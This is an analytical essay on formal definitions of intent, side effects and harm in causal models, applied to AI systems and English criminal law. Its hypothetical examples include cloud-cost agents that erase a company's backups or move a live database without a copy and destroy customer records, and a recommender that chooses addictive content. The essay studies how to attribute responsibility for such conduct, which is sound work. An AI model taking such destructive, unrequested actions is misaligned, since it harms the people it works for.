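We could instead ask what the agent would do if it could not get the outcome. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published an earlier definition in 2015, which Ashton found ambiguous and restated as a procedure. We start with the agent's best policy and the best outcome it could lead to. Working backwards from the last variable the agent can affect, we forbid each variable in turn from taking the value it has in that outcome and recalculate the best policy. If the best policy changes, the agent intended that value.

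If the insurer cannot pay, planting the bomb is worth −50 and the owner goes shopping instead, so the owner intends the payout. If the plane cannot explode, planting it is worth 0 and the owner still goes shopping, so the owner intends the explosion. If nobody can die, planting it is worth 100 and the owner plants it anyway, so the deaths are a side effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the 2015 definition differently, as a search for the smallest set of variables that, once fixed, would make another action at least as good. Described this way, it is close to their own definition. But blocking, as Ashton describes it, can give a different answer, so it is worth considering separately.

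Suppose the owner has two insurance policies that pay 100 each, so the bomb is worth 200 − 50 = 150. If we guarantee one payout, shopping is worth 101, which is still less than the bomb. If we guarantee both, shopping is worth 201, which is more. Neither payout is enough alone, so the pair is minimal and the owner intends both. Blocking the payouts one at a time would imply that the owner intends neither, because with either one blocked, the bomb is still worth 50, which beats shopping. That result is absurd, since the money is the only reason for the bombing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner designed their definition with this kind of case in mind. In their example, a man bombs a lunch table and gains 50 units of utility from each of two deaths.

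The definition is less convincing if one policy pays much less than the other. If the second policy pays only 40, the bomb is worth 90. Guaranteeing the larger payout alone would make shopping worth 101, which is enough for the owner to prefer it, so under the definition the owner does not intend the smaller payout. In one sense this is right, because nobody with these utilities would bomb a plane for an extra 40. But the owner bought the second policy and expected it to pay, so it seems odd to say that the owner did not intend to collect on it.

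### Outcomes the agent could not influence

Requiring an intended value to be the best one possible causes problems when chance is involved. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a program that recommends videos and earns reward when people watch them. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The program can show either one, or it can show addictive content that the user will watch regardless of preference. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program a high reward even though it cannot cause this to happen.

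Suppose an awake user watches for one hour and a sleeping user leaves the app on for eight. Eight hours is the best possible value, so under the 2018 definition the program intends eight hours of viewing, which it cannot influence. It does not intend the one hour from awake users, even though it chose the addictive content to get that hour. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipate this problem. They admit that it sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket "intends" to win the top prize, and suggest "hopes" instead. They also suggest counting all reasonably good outcomes as intended, which would add the awake users' viewing but would not remove the sleeping users'.

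Ward and colleagues solve this by guaranteeing an outcome only in some settings. Under their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if that setting belongs to a set where guaranteeing the outcome throughout would make a reference policy at least as good as the agent's own, and no smaller set would do the same. As in the 2018 definition, the outcome can be one of several that are needed together. When the user is asleep, the app records eight hours whatever the program recommends, so guaranteeing those hours adds nothing, and the smallest sets exclude those settings. They prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's subjective model.

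Requiring the smallest set of settings can exclude results that the agent wanted but that came about in an unlikely way. Suppose the plane owner's claim goes to the insurer's main office with probability 0.9, to a branch office with probability 0.05, and otherwise to an office that refuses to pay. The main office and the branch would both pay, so the bomb is worth 95 − 50 = 45. Guaranteeing the payout only when the main office handles the claim makes shopping worth 90 + 1 = 91, which already exceeds 45. Guaranteeing it only at the branch makes shopping worth 6. No smallest set includes the branch, so under this rule an owner whom the branch pays did not intentionally cause the payout. This conflicts with Ashton's requirement that an intended result need not be likely. The distant assassin case avoids the problem only because the assassin has no likelier way to succeed.

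Both definitions also handle another hard case well, from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis plans to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he becomes so agitated by the plan that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. In Louis's subjective model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so hitting the pedestrian would not harm his uncle.

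Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same answer a step earlier. They count an action as intended only if the agent had an alternative and expected the action to be at least as good as every alternative. Louis thought he was about to hit a stranger and would have preferred not to, so the collision was not an intended action. Louis's plan does not change this, because one of the extra requirements in Ashton's draft is that an agent must intend the result at the time it acts.

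### What the causal graph can rule out

Ward and colleagues' *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that a causal graph can rule out some intentions even if an investigator doesn't know the probabilities or utilities. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to the outcome and then on to one of its utility nodes. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. No path leads from the car to anything Bob values, so he did not intend to destroy it.

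The paper calls this result *soundness*. It also proves a *completeness* theorem, which states that for any graph with such a path, the agent does intend the outcome under some equations and probabilities. Nobody could therefore devise a stricter test using the graph alone, but a particular agent need not have intended every outcome on such a path.

In the plane bombing case, the owner would rather nobody died, so the graph has a path from the decision to the bomb, the explosion, the deaths and finally the owner's utility. A path to a utility node can represent a reason against acting as well as a reason for it, so the graph alone cannot show that the deaths were unintended, although the calculation can. If the owner were indifferent to the deaths, the graph would have no arrow from them to utility, and that would be enough to show they were unintended.

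The theorems also assume that the agent makes a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy, and that the outside variables are independent of one another. The graph must be correct too. If an engineer drawing a trading program's graph leaves out the arrow from a competitor's losses to the program's reward, the test will rule out an intention that the program may have.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, had used the same path condition with other colleagues in 2021 to define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if it would matter to the agent whether its decision could influence that variable separately from everything else. The idea comes from AI safety research on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else. For example, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee needs beans, a working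 espresso machine and nobody switching the robot off before it finishes. If the robot takes steps to secure these things, it intends them as means.

Incentives and intentions can differ even though they share the same path condition. The plane owner has an instrumental control incentive over the deaths, because the owner's utility would rise from 50 to 100 if the owner could collect the money and spare the passengers. But the owner does not intend the deaths. A safety engineer who finds this kind of incentive knows that the outcome matters to the agent, but still has to work out whether the agent is trying to bring it about or would prefer to avoid it.

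### Choosing the reference action

The plane owner has only one alternative to the bomb, but most agents have many, and the choice of reference action can change what they count as intending. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school and each clinic at one unit. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has overheads of one unit. Daniel chooses programme 1, which is worth 8 units after overheads.

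If we compare programme 1 with every alternative, Daniel would switch to programme 2 if the 5 schools were guaranteed, because he would then get 5 schools and 5 clinics for a total of 9. Guaranteeing the 4 clinics would not make him switch. The definition therefore implies that he intends to support schools but not clinics. If we compare programme 1 only with doing nothing, he would stop only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this answer, and suggest that the natural default is often to do nothing or to do what other people expect.

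Doing nothing is not always the right comparison, though. In another of their examples, a man can either save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George without ruining them. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and he counts the trouble of any rescue as a loss of 1. Saving George is worth 9 to him and saving Tom and Jim 8.5, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George. But if we include the rescue of Tom and Jim as a reference action, he also intended to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including whatever society regards as the moral choice, because a comparison with inaction alone can miss a motive like this.

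This gives the modeller freedom that a defendant could exploit. Suppose the plane owner hid the bomb in the hold but could have hidden it in the cabin with the same results. If hiding it in the cabin is one of the reference actions, that alternative is already as good as the owner's choice before we guarantee anything. The smallest sufficient set is then empty, so by this definition the owner intended nothing, not even the payout. Adding shopping to the reference actions does not help, because the calculation uses the best one. It would therefore make sense for a court to exclude alternatives that would do the same harm and compare the system's action with lawful ones, since the purpose of the inquiry is to find out why the system did not do something lawful instead.

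### Agents whose goals are unknown or inconsistent

All three definitions assume that the utility function is known and that the agent chooses the best available action. Ashton conceded that these are strong assumptions.

The utility function must also cover the impossible worlds that a guarantee creates, such as one in which the insurer pays for a plane that never exploded. Ashton asks whether the owner should get any utility from such a payment. If the owner's utility function gives 100 only for a payout that follows an explosion, guaranteeing the payout leaves shopping worth 1, while guaranteeing the explosion still makes it worth 51. The owner would then intend the explosion but not the money. Ashton thinks influence models handle this more naturally because they have separate utility nodes. If one node depends only on the payout, the money is worth 100 with or without an explosion.

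Judging intent does not depend much on the exact numbers. If the payout is worth 100 and shopping is worth 1, the owner prefers to plant the bomb as long as the deaths subtract less than 99. Anywhere in that range, the owner intends the payout and the explosion but not the deaths. If the owner instead hates the passengers, so that their deaths add 50, the bomb is worth 150. Shopping is worth 101 with the payout guaranteed, 51 with the deaths guaranteed and 151 with both. The owner would switch to shopping only if both were guaranteed, and therefore intends both. A court would thus need to establish whether the owner wanted the deaths, which courts already do, but not how much the owner minded them.

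The assumption that the agent chooses the best action is harder to relax. If the deaths were worth −150 to the owner, planting the bomb would be worth −50 and shopping would be better. An owner who planted the bomb anyway, out of confusion or bad arithmetic, would intend nothing under the 2018 definition or Ward and colleagues' refinement of it, because shopping was better even without guaranteeing any outcome. Yet a bomber who miscalculates still bombs the plane for the money. We could avoid this result by inferring from the bombing that the deaths mattered less to the owner than we had assumed, but then we would be choosing the utilities to fit the behaviour they are supposed to explain, and a prosecutor and a defendant may choose different ones.

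Software may be easier to examine than a human defendant. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, points out that most AI systems are built to maximise an objective, and that many also learn a value function, which estimates the reward they will receive from each state onwards. He imagines a delivery drone that must take the shortest route between opposite corners of a three-by-three city grid with a no-fly zone in the central square. If its value function gives the starting square −2.8, its expected route was two diagonal legs straight through the zone, whereas a value of −3.4 means its expected route went around. If the wind blows the drone into the zone in the second case, its policy and its value function are both evidence that it did not intend to go there.

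However, a value function cannot replace the guarantee calculation, because it scores whole states. In the plane bombing, the state in which the insurer pays and everyone is dead has a value of 50. Investigators cannot tell from that number whether the money or the deaths made the state attractive. They also cannot always extract a utility or value function from a system, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition based on how a system's behaviour changes when someone guarantees an outcome.

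Intent is harder to judge in programs that choose actions without predicting the results. Many successful game-playing programs are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions tend to earn reward but not what those actions do. Ashton thinks most people would say a program that plays Pac-Man intends to complete each level, even though it only reacts to what is on the screen. If intent requires foresight, such a program never intends anything, and a company could protect itself by choosing that design. In a later paper, Ashton partly answers this problem by observing that model-free programs plan implicitly, since their estimates of future reward carry information about which later states are desirable. He also suggests that courts judge these systems by an objective standard, which would mean no longer requiring that foresight be determined by the agent's own beliefs.

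## Telling side effects from intended means

Once an investigator knows what an agent directly intended, anything else its action caused may count as a "side effect". AI researchers were already using that term when Ashton wrote about it in 2022, and he thought they used it too broadly.

### How engineers and doctors use the term

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues listed avoiding negative side effects among five main problems in AI safety. On Ashton's reading, they meant any bad effect of a system's policy that its reward function does not explicitly include. Other researchers then looked for ways to prevent such effects without having to list them all. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed impact penalties, which push a system to complete its task while changing the world as little as possible. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed that a system should keep possible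 future tasks achievable. Ashton jokes that the field was preoccupied with the safety of vases, which a household robot might knock over while crossing a room. Engineers who build AI agents still often call any unrequested change, such as a file deleted along the way, a side effect.

This usage is good enough if the only purpose is to prevent harm. Ashton replies that some harms will occur despite everyone's best efforts, and that identifying the true side effects can help explain why a policy is going wrong. He adds that a method for avoiding one kind of "side effect" may not work on another. The usage also raises a worry about responsibility, because the system may have been trying to bring about a harm that nobody thought to put in the reward function.

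Ashton takes his alternative from medicine, where one standard definition describes a side effect as a reaction "secondary to the intended therapeutic effect". He argues that, on this definition, nobody can identify an algorithm's side effects without knowing its purpose and the causal mechanisms through which it acts.

The medical definition of a side effect is less settled than this suggests. In *What are side effects?*, Due (2023) notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and the Food and Drug Administration define a side effect as an "adverse reaction". This leaves out welcome side effects, such as the thicker hair that some men grow when they take finasteride for an enlarged prostate. The World Health Organization's definition covers only unintended effects at a normal dose, which excludes the effects of accidental overdoses and of drugs in early trials, where the normal dose is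 not yet known.

Due also points out that whether something is a side effect depends on whose intentions we consider. Thinner blood is a side effect for someone who takes aspirin for a headache, but the intended effect for someone who takes it to thin their blood. An effect of the same pill can even be intended by the patient but a side effect for the doctor, if the patient secretly wants the pill for a different reason than the doctor prescribed it. An AI agent and the company that deploys it can differ in the same way. If the agent destroys files to save money, the destruction may be an intended means in the agent's plan but a side effect of the company's. An investigator who calls something a side effect should therefore say whose intentions they are considering.

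### Ashton's procedure

Ashton identifies the side effects of a policy in three steps:

1. Find all the outcomes that the policy intends.
2. Add the intermediate outcomes that are necessary for them. Ashton calls this the "omelette requirement", presumably because nobody can intend an omelette without intending to break eggs.
3. Count everything else that causally depends on the policy as a side effect.

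He adds that a side effect may fail to occur even when the intended outcome does.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its cloud computing costs. The agent saves $400 a month, but the company's backups disappear. The main database then fails, and the company loses its customer records. Four variables each equal 1 if an event happens: D (the agent acts), S (the bill falls), B (the backups are gone) and R (the records are lost). The loss could have happened in two ways.

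| | Erasing the backups | Closing an account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | erases the backups to save on storage | closes an old account to end its flat monthly fee |
| Backups | B = D | B = D and U_P |
| Bill | S = B | S = D |
| Records | R = B and U_F | R = B and U_F |

U_P equals 1 if the provider wipes closed accounts, and U_F equals 1 if the main database fails. We assume that both equal 1, that the agent values only the $400, and that its only alternative is to do nothing.

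The guarantee calculation used for the plane owner also works here. If the agent erases the backups, guaranteeing their deletion would give it the $400 even if it did nothing, so the deletion is a means. Guaranteeing the loss of the records would save it nothing, so that loss is a side effect. If the agent closes the account, guaranteeing the deletion would not end the monthly fee, so the deletion is a side effect, as is the loss of the records. Under the engineering definition, the deletion would be a side effect in both cases, because the reward function depends only on the bill.

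The company's records would look much the same either way, with a lower bill, no backups and lost data. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring purposes. Someone who takes up a sport may lose weight, get fit, live longer and win medals, and a complete causal graph of these effects would not show which of them the person wanted. If we guess that the aim was to get fit, the real aim could be a later effect in the same chain (a longer life), an earlier one (losing weight) or one on a separate branch (medals).

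Compagno proposes blocking one effect and seeing whether the action continues. If athletes train just as often after being banned from competitions, medals were probably not their reason for training. Investigators could similarly make the backups impossible to delete, tell the agent, and run it again. An agent that was erasing the backups to save on storage should now leave them alone, but one that was closing the account should still close it. Blocking an effect also blocks everything that depends on it, so this test cannot always distinguish a means from an end. That does not matter for Ashton's procedure, which counts neither as a side effect.

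### Effects that are too remote, and aims that fail

Ashton's third step seems to include too much. In one of Due's examples, someone takes an aspirin, feels better, goes to visit friends and is hit by a car. The accident was unintended and would not have happened without the aspirin, but nobody would call it a side effect of aspirin. Similarly, if the company spends its $400 on a team lunch and an employee gets food poisoning, the illness causally depends on the agent's policy.

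Due therefore requires a side effect to result from what the drug is capable of doing, and gives two arguments that the car accident fails this requirement. The first is that whether the car hits the person depends only on whether they leave the house, so changing whether they take the aspirin makes no difference. This works only if we hold the decision to leave fixed, and in the story the aspirin changed that decision. The second, better argument is that the link between aspirin and car accidents is too unstable to count, because it would disappear if almost any detail were different. This resembles the legal idea that some results are too remote. Ashton's procedure could borrow that limit, so that a court would not have to classify the food poisoning at all.

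The procedure also needs a separate category for failed aims. Suppose a robot surgeon operates to save a patient's life and the patient dies. The robot was trying to affect whether the patient lives, so the death is not secondary to its purpose. Ashton says that when an outcome takes a value other than the intended one, the result is not a side effect, and tentatively suggests calling it an "adverse outcome". If the patient survives but the operation damages their voice, the damage is a side effect.

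Whether a harm is a side effect depends on what the robot was trying to do. If its designers rewarded it only for removing the whole tumour, and it did so while the patient bled to death, then it achieved its aim and the death was a side effect. An investigator should look at the robot's actual objective, which may differ from the one the hospital advertises. Ashton's term "side effect" is also easy to confuse with medicine's "adverse event", which Due describes as covering injuries from medical care in general, including those from operating on the wrong patient.

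### The problem of closeness

The distinction between means and side effects is much older than causal graphs. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, which comes from Catholic moral theology, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Philosophers often illustrate this with two bomber pilots, one who bombs a munitions factory knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby, and another who bombs civilians to demoralise the enemy.

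The doctrine has a well-known difficulty, the *problem of closeness*. In an example made famous by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a group of explorers inside as the water rises. They blow him out with dynamite. Almost everybody finds it absurd to say that the explorers intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect, even though they needed only to get his body out of the way. The death is too close to what they intended, but it is difficult to say what "too close" means.

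Causal graphs make this defence easy to construct. In the example of the agent that erases the backups, we can add a variable F that equals 1 if the agent frees the storage space. The agent's command frees the space (F = D), which lowers the bill (S = F). Freeing the space also destroys the backups if nobody has another copy (B = F and U_C). If we guarantee that the backups are gone while the agent does nothing, the bill stays the same, as though the files had become unreadable but still took up space. The loss of the backups therefore counts as a side effect in this more detailed model, even though the agent and its behaviour have not changed.

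One answer is to treat two variables as a single outcome if one could not change without the other. This works for the cave example, because a man cannot be blown to pieces and still be alive. The deaths in the plane bombing remain a side effect, because a plane can explode after everyone has parachuted out. A similar objection applied to the variable ONLY_B in the trading example.

But this answer does not cover every case. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett observed that the pilot who bombs civilians only needs them to *seem* dead until the war is over. People can seem dead without being dead, so the variables are separate and the deaths count as a side effect again. Likewise, an agent could free the space by moving the backups to cheaper storage instead of destroying them, so we cannot merge F and B.

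Warren Quinn, another philosopher, proposed testing instead whether the agent intended to involve the victims in something it foresaw would harm them. The second pilot needs his bombs to hit civilians, and the explorers need the dynamite to move the man, so both fail the test even if they did not strictly intend a death. The first pilot passes because his plan would work just as well if the area around the factory were empty. An investigator could apply the test to a causal graph by checking whether any outcome the agent intended is something that happens to the victim or the victim's property.

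Quinn's test gives sensible results for the cloud agent at either level of detail. The agent that erases the backups needs to remove them from storage, so it intends to do something to them, whereas the agent that closes the account doesn't need anything to happen to the backups. The drawback is that the test only establishes whether a defendant intended to do something to the victim, while a statute against intentional killing requires that the defendant intended a death. The law can sometimes avoid this problem by using oblique intent, which doesn't depend on how finely the outcomes are divided.

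### When a side effect is a harm

Thicker hair is a side effect of finasteride but not a harm. To say when an effect is harmful, we need to compare it with something, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make two comparisons. An action harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse for that person than a *default utility*, roughly the level of wellbeing they could reasonably expect; and
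2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The action *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have left them worse off. The second condition uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values.

The main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The self-driving car will crash in 8 seconds, but its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, the driver, which injures him. His injury is a side effect, because the car would have steered into the fence even if Bob had been certain to walk away unhurt.

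Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him and 0 if he hits the stationary car. The default utility is 1. The car did not actually hit the stationary car. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the car had not steered into the fence, Bob would be unhurt, so steering harmed him. But if the car had not steered and we let the equations determine what happens next, it would hit the stationary car and Bob's utility would fall to 0. Steering therefore did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

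Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the stationary car and returned to his lane. If the model includes this option and he is right about his driving, the alternative has a utility of 1, so the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute and claim only to have traced it to the list of actions that the car could have taken. A court should be wary of accepting the manufacturer's list, since the manufacturer chose which options to build into the car. Otherwise, a company could avoid findings of strict harm by giving its products fewer options.

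The default utility is just as open to dispute. Beckers and colleagues use it to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. A customer who does not tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects tips. Similarly, a cloud agent can harm a company by destroying backups the company was paying to keep, but an agent that decides not to make extra backups nobody requested has only failed to benefit it.

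Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, also define harm using causal models, but, as Beckers and colleagues describe it, they compare what the agent did with a default *action*. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug according to clinical guidelines, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction as a side effect, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did what the default required, so under this definition there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though prescribing the drug was the right thing to do. Their definition seems better for grading fault, because a court can recognise the patient's injury first and then decide separately whether anyone was to blame.

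## Side effects the system foresaw as nearly certain

The owner who bombs a plane for the insurance money does not directly intend the deaths but can still be convicted of murder. The owner foresaw the deaths as virtually certain, which English law can treat as oblique intent and the Model Penal Code as knowledge.

Ashton expects this level of fault to matter more for software than direct intent does. An algorithm is less likely to aim at a crime than to pursue a single goal with little common sense and, along the way, do something that would be a crime if a person did it.

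### Why an unwanted result can count as intended

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham introduced the idea of oblique intention with the example of a hunter who shoots at a stag while realising that he is just as likely to hit King William II. Bentham thought that if the hunter killed the king, he would do so intentionally, though only obliquely. Modern law requires much more certainty than Bentham's hunter had, but the reasons for treating foreseen side effects as intended have not changed much.

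One reason to count foreseen side effects is practical. If only aims counted, as Ashton notes, anyone accused of a crime could claim to have been aiming at something else. There is also a moral reason. Lord Diplock, dissenting in a 1974 murder appeal, saw no difference in law between someone who acts in order to produce an evil result and someone who acts "knowing full well" that it is likely. Both could have prevented the harm by doing nothing.

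Ordinary speech also counts a side effect as intended, at least when the actor is sure of it. In the House of Lords' *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge imagined a man at London airport who boards a plane he knows is bound for Manchester. Manchester is the last place he wants to be, and he boards only to escape pursuit. He still clearly intends to go there, even though engine trouble might divert the plane to Luton. Under the guarantee calculation, Manchester would be a side effect, because any destination out of his pursuers' reach would do.

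### From "highly probable" to "virtually certain"

If the law counts too many foreseen results as intended, reckless killings become murder. English judges took almost four decades to decide which foreseen results should count.

In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a driver with stolen goods in his car sped away from a policeman who was clinging to the side. The policeman fell in front of another car and died. The House of Lords held that the driver was guilty of murder if a reasonable person would have foreseen death or serious injury as likely. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and since then juries have had to consider what the defendant actually foresaw.

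Courts still had to decide how likely the defendant must have thought the harm was. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love after checking that the man they both wanted was not there. She said she only wanted to frighten the rival, but two children died. The trial judge told the jury that she had the necessary intent if she knew that serious injury was "highly probable". The Lords upheld her conviction by three votes to two, with Lord Diplock dissenting, and the three judges in the majority gave different reasons.

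*Moloney* concerned a drunken soldier who raced his stepfather to load a shotgun. The stepfather dared him to pull the trigger. He did, but said he had not realised where the gun was pointing. The trial judge told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees will "probably" happen. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter, and Lord Bridge wrote that the foreseen probability must be "little short of overwhelming". He also suggested asking juries whether the death was a "natural consequence" of the act. A year later, the Lords heard the case of two striking miners who had pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed a taxi driver who was taking another miner to work. They decided that Lord Bridge's question was misleading because it left out probability.

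The Court of Appeal supplied the present test in *Nedrick* (1986), where a man had killed a child by pouring paraffin through a front door and lighting it. The House of Lords approved the test in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and killed his three-month-old son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to injure the baby seriously. The judge first gave the jury the *Nedrick* test, but the next day told them that awareness of a "substantial risk" was enough. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

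In an English murder trial where the defendant may not have wanted the result, the jury may now find intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. Serious injury is included because intending to cause it is enough for murder.

### Whether foresight is intent or only evidence of it

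In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn summarised the effect of the *Nedrick* test as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". That sounds like a definition of intention, whereas Lord Bridge had treated foresight in *Moloney* as evidence from which a jury may, but need not, infer intention. *Moloney* itself is inconsistent on this point. The commentary *Woollin: more on foresight and all that* notes that Lord Bridge made an exception for results foreseen as a "moral certainty", such as arriving in Manchester after boarding a plane known to be going there, and classed those as intended.

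The jury direction leaves open whether foresight of a virtual certainty amounts to intention, because it states when jurors may *not* find intention but not when they must. The Lords also changed the jury's task from "inferring" intention to "finding" it, for clarity, but the argument continued. According to PastPaperHero, a revision site for law students, the Court of Appeal treated *Woollin* as a rule of evidence in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). Lexis+'s glossary entry *Intention meaning* likewise states that foresight of a virtual certainty can support a finding of intention but does not automatically amount to it.

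A formal definition of oblique intent has to adopt the reading that foresight of virtual certainty is intent, not just evidence of it. On that reading, an investigator who has established what a system foresaw has also established whether it had intent. If foresight is only evidence, a jury could reach different verdicts on two systems with identical expectations, and no formula could predict which verdict each would receive. The definition also has to allow for Lord Steyn's warning that "intent" need not mean the same thing in every crime, so a test that works for murder may not work for fraud.

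The dispute could soon affect how English law grades murder, too. In *Law of homicide* (2026), a consultation that closed on 30 September, the Law Commission provisionally proposes that unlawful killing with intent to kill be first-degree murder, and that killing with intent to cause serious injury be second-degree murder. The grade of the plane owner's offence could then depend on whether foreseeing the deaths counts as intending to kill.

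### Harm that is certain only if the plan succeeds

*Woollin* and the Model Penal Code's "knowingly" both concern how likely the harm is given what the defendant did. The Law Commission proposed a different formula in 1993, and a Home Office draft Bill later used it in clause 14. Under that clause, a person also intends a result that is not his purpose if he knows that achieving his purpose would bring it about "in the ordinary course of events".

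The reference to success makes oblique intent consistent with direct intent, which does not require the aim to be likely to succeed. It would be odd if a person could escape responsibility for a harm that was bound to accompany success just because success was unlikely. The clause never became law, and in 2015 the Law Commission concluded that reforming offences against the person did not require a definition of intention.

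Ashton includes both ideas in his formal definition. Suppose an agent takes action a and directly intends an outcome ô, and let o\* be an outcome that involves different variables. The agent obliquely intends o\*, with a threshold C somewhere between 0 and 1, if it passes either of these tests:

- Action test: Pr(o\* given a) > C
- Success test: Pr(o\* given a and ô) > C

For the action test, we add up the probabilities of all the settings in which o\* happens if the agent does a. For the success test, we add up the probabilities of the settings in which both o\* and ô happen, and divide by the total probability of the settings in which ô happens. Both tests use probabilities from the agent's subjective model.

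In the plane bombing, p_E, p_I and p_D are the probabilities that the bomb would go off, that the insurer would pay after an explosion, and that an explosion would kill everyone. After the owner plants the bomb, the probability of the deaths is p_E × p_D. Given that the insurer pays, it is

(p_E × p_I × p_D) / (p_E × p_I) = p_D.

The reliability of the bomb cancels out, because an insurer that has paid must have had an explosion to pay for.

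If the bomb is sure to explode and an explosion is sure to kill, both probabilities are 1 and the owner obliquely intends the deaths under either test. Ashton then supposes that the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, while everything else stays certain. The probability of the deaths given that the owner plants the bomb falls to 0.015, so they fail the action test for any sensible threshold C. Their probability given the payout is still 1, so they pass the success test for every C.

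We have to adjust the owner's utilities for this example to work. With utilities of 100 for the payout, −50 for the deaths and 1 for shopping, planting the unreliable bomb has an expected utility of 0.015 × 50 = 0.75, so a rational owner would go shopping. If the deaths count for −20 instead, the expected utility is 0.015 × 80 = 1.2, and the owner plants the bomb for the money.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a software agent moves a company's live database to a cheaper server without making a copy. It knows that the move has a 1% chance of working and that a failure will destroy the records. The probability of losing the records is 0.99 given the action, but 0 given success.

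| | Harm given the action | Harm given success | *Woollin* and "knowingly" | Draft clause 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure bomb | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1.5% bomb | 0.015 | 1 | no | yes |
| Database move | 0.99 | 0 | yes | no |

(The *Woollin* column applies its standard of certainty to the database by analogy, since the case itself concerned murder.)

The draft clause seems to give the better verdict on the unreliable bomb. A driver who speeds to a meeting may also run a 1.5% risk of killing someone, but she hopes to arrive on time without killing anybody, and she can. The plane owner, by contrast, hopes for an event that is certain to include the deaths. The action test would also give a bomber who wanted to avoid a murder conviction a reason to buy a less reliable detonator.

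Neither test covers every case that troubled the judges. Lord Bridge described a terrorist who plants a time bomb in a public building, gives a warning and is virtually certain that a bomb disposal squad will try to defuse it. The bomb kills one of the squad. The terrorist did not foresee that death as virtually certain, and if the aim was to destroy an empty building, success would not have made the death certain either. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn accepted this gap because the terrorist could still be convicted of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence. He would presumably have said the same about the unreliable bomb.

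Ashton counts it as an advantage that his definition does not mention the agent's utilities, which investigators may not know. They can apply the action test without the utilities, because they only need to know that the agent was aiming at something other than the side effect. To apply the success test, they need to know what the agent was aiming at, which may require knowing its utilities. If investigators don't know a system's aims, they can use only the action test, which the unreliable bomber does not meet.

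### Sunrises and bankruptcies

Read literally, Ashton's formula absurdly implies that the owner obliquely intends tomorrow's sunrise, because the sun will almost certainly rise if the owner plants the bomb. Ashton calls o\* a "side effect", which suggests that the action must cause it, but neither test requires this.

The formula would not mislead a court. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), a guide for judges on directing juries, explains that any offence that requires a result also requires proof that the defendant caused it. The formula would cause more trouble for an engineer who used it to control a program. Somebody will certainly die on the roads tomorrow whatever the program does, so if it had to reject every plan by which it obliquely intended a death, it would reject every plan.

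The success test also produces a less obvious error. Suppose a trading program bets that a struggling airline will go bankrupt, an event to which it assigns a 5% probability, and the bet is too small to affect the airline. The bankruptcy is certain *given that the bet pays off*, so under the test the program obliquely intends it. The error arises because a plan's success is evidence about the conditions that made success possible, as well as about the plan's effects.

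We could try to solve both problems by requiring the action to make the outcome more likely. But this fails for the two trading agents that each sell 60,000 shares when the limit is 50,000. If each knows that the other will sell, neither makes the breach any more likely, yet each sale is part of its cause. A better solution is to count only the settings in which the action is an actual cause of the outcome, or part of one:

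- Action test: Pr(a causes o\*, given a) > C
- Success test: Pr(a causes o\*, given a and ô) > C

Under the revised action test, the sunrise and the bankruptcy now score 0, and the deaths on the plane score the same as before. The revised test is also closer to the legal texts, since the Code refers to conduct that "will cause" a result and the *Woollin* direction refers to a certainty "as a result of the defendant's actions".

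Ashton's 2022 journal article on definitions of intent already has this requirement. Its definition, stated in words, requires that the action, alone or together with the intended result, cause the side effect, and that the agent regard this as almost certain. So the omission is a fault in the earlier formula, not in his idea of oblique intent.

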